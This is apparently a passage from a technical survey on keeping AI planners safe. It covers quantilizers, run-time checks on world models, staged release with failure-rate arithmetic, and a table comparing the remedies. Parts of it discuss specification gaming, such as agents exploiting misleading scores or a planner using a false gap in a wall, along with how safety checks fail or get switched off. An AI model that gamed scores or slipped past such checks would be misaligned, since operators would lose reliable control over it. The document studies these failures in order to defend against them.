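The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. Suppose an accident takes five particular moves in a row, and the base distribution picks each of them one time in ten. Sampling from the base distribution then causes the accident once in 100,000 attempts, but a quantilizer with q = 10 percent could pick all five moves every time. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to tasks with many steps. It treats the unknown harm as a penalty in the reward, and relates this to assuming that harms are independent. An accident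 that depends on a particular combination of steps may not fit that assumption.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, ran one of the few experiments on quantilization, using three simple games with deliberately misleading scores. In all three, quantilizers did better than an agent trained to maximize the score. But in two, they did somewhat worse than imitation of the human players, which requires no score. The networks could only approximate the base distribution, so the guarantee did not strictly apply to them.

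### Checks while the system is running

New tasks and surroundings need a different remedy. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers have validated for certain weather and sensor conditions. Once in use, the car must keep determining whether those conditions still hold and, if not, how that affects safety.

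A check that relies only on the world model's own predictions can fail when the operator needs it. Yu describes a system that loses track of an obstacle, predicts a clear path and drives along it. Checking the path with the same model gives the same wrong answer. The problem is worse for a planner that considers many candidates, since Khattar and colleagues found that the number of unsafe actions that looked safe in the simulator grew with the size of the search.

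The check therefore needs information from outside the prediction, such as what happened after the last action. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a method that uses new observations to estimate how wrong the world model has been and adjusts its safety estimate for the current situation. On the Wall task, comparing prediction and observation after the first block of moves should show that the robot went twice as far as predicted.

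This comes too late for some errors. In the corridor with a pit between positions 12 and 13, every prediction is correct until the robot falls in. Checking whether the robot is still within the tested conditions would do better there. If testers only sent the robot left from position 0, the software could stop it at position 1, because no test covered anything to the right.

*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) describes a design in which the software checks whether the observations are recent, whether the model applies to the situation, whether evidence supports the risk estimate, and whether a backup action is still possible. A separate safety filter then accepts, changes or rejects the planned action. Checking for a backup action matters because stopping takes time. A vehicle moving at 10 meters a second that reacts after 0.3 seconds and brakes at 5 meters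 per second squared needs 13 meters to stop. If it detects an obstacle 12 meters away, it will still hit the obstacle even though the alarm is correct.

Strict checks also interrupt harmless work. If a check raises a false alarm on 1 percent of steps, it interrupts 63 percent of 100-step tasks, and operators may then loosen it or turn it off. A loose check misses differences that nobody thought to measure. The software can compare the light level or the robot's position with the tested range, but it can't compare the floor's strength if the robot has no sensor for it.

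### Releasing in stages

Developers can increase the number of users, the number of copies, the search budget or the planning horizon in steps, and test the planner again before each step.

For the number of decisions, the benefit of smaller stages is easy to calculate. Suppose a planner has made n decisions without a failure, and the next stage allows ten times as many of the same kind. By the rule of three, that stage should contain at most about 30 failures on average, or 6 if it allows only twice as many. Going directly from 100,000 failure-free decisions to 100 million could bring 3,000 failures. Reaching 100 million in stages takes three tenfold increases or ten doublings.

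Stages only help if someone notices the failures. An operator who noticed every failure immediately could stop after the first one and would not need stages. Stages limit how many failures happen before anyone reviews the results, so each stage has to last long enough for slow or hidden damage to appear.

A longer horizon or larger budget can produce new kinds of plans, and a long record with the old settings is little evidence of how safe those plans are. Developers need to repeat the pre-deployment test at the new setting. The 50-problem test that Tian and colleagues suggest is small enough to run before every increase, but even 50 results without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 6 percent. The paired comparison that Li and colleagues use for shrinking a budget would also work for raising one. If the planner solves an episode with the old budget but fails it with the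 new one, the larger search has introduced that failure, and testers can examine it before release.

Changing one setting at a time makes failures easier to explain, but it can miss failures that need two changes. Suppose the operator first doubles the horizon while keeping a small search budget. The planner could now use a false gap at the far end of the wall, but its search rarely finds such a long plan, so the stage reveals no problem. When the operator later raises the budget, the planner finds the gap. The new budget therefore needs testing at the new horizon, even if it passed at the old one. With five settings that can each be low or high, there are 32 combinations, and testing each change separately covers only 6.

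### Which changes each remedy covers

| Remedy | Search budget | Horizon | Online adaptation | New tasks and users | More copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on budget and horizon | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only if it covers the whole group |
| Round-trip check | Partly | Untested | Needs retraining if the encoder changes | Untested | Partly |
| Pessimistic scoring | Partly | Untested | Needs refitting | Weakly | Partly |
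| Quantilizer | Yes | No | Yes, if the base distribution stays fixed | No | Not if the operator keeps the best result |
| Run-time checks | No | Partly | Partly | Yes, for differences they measure | No |
| Staged release | Yes | With a new test | With repeated tests | Yes, but often after a first failure | Yes |

Combining a cap with a better planner does not cover new tasks. For example, the trip to position 15 in the corridor takes the tested number of moves and the tested budget, and it passes the round-trip check. Run-time checks help with unfamiliar situations, but not with rare failures under familiar conditions, which a thousand copies will reach sooner than one. Releasing the system in stages limits the damage from these failures if the system stays the same long enough for the results of one stage to apply to the next. A system that learns from every task may have changed by then,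 so developers would have to freeze it between stages or repeat the tests as it learns.

Even with all these measures, a robot could meet a weak stretch of floor that looks like the floor in the test. The plan is short, its actions match its predictions, and no sensor reports anything unusual. The staged release determines how many robots are on that floor by the time the operator hears about the first fall.
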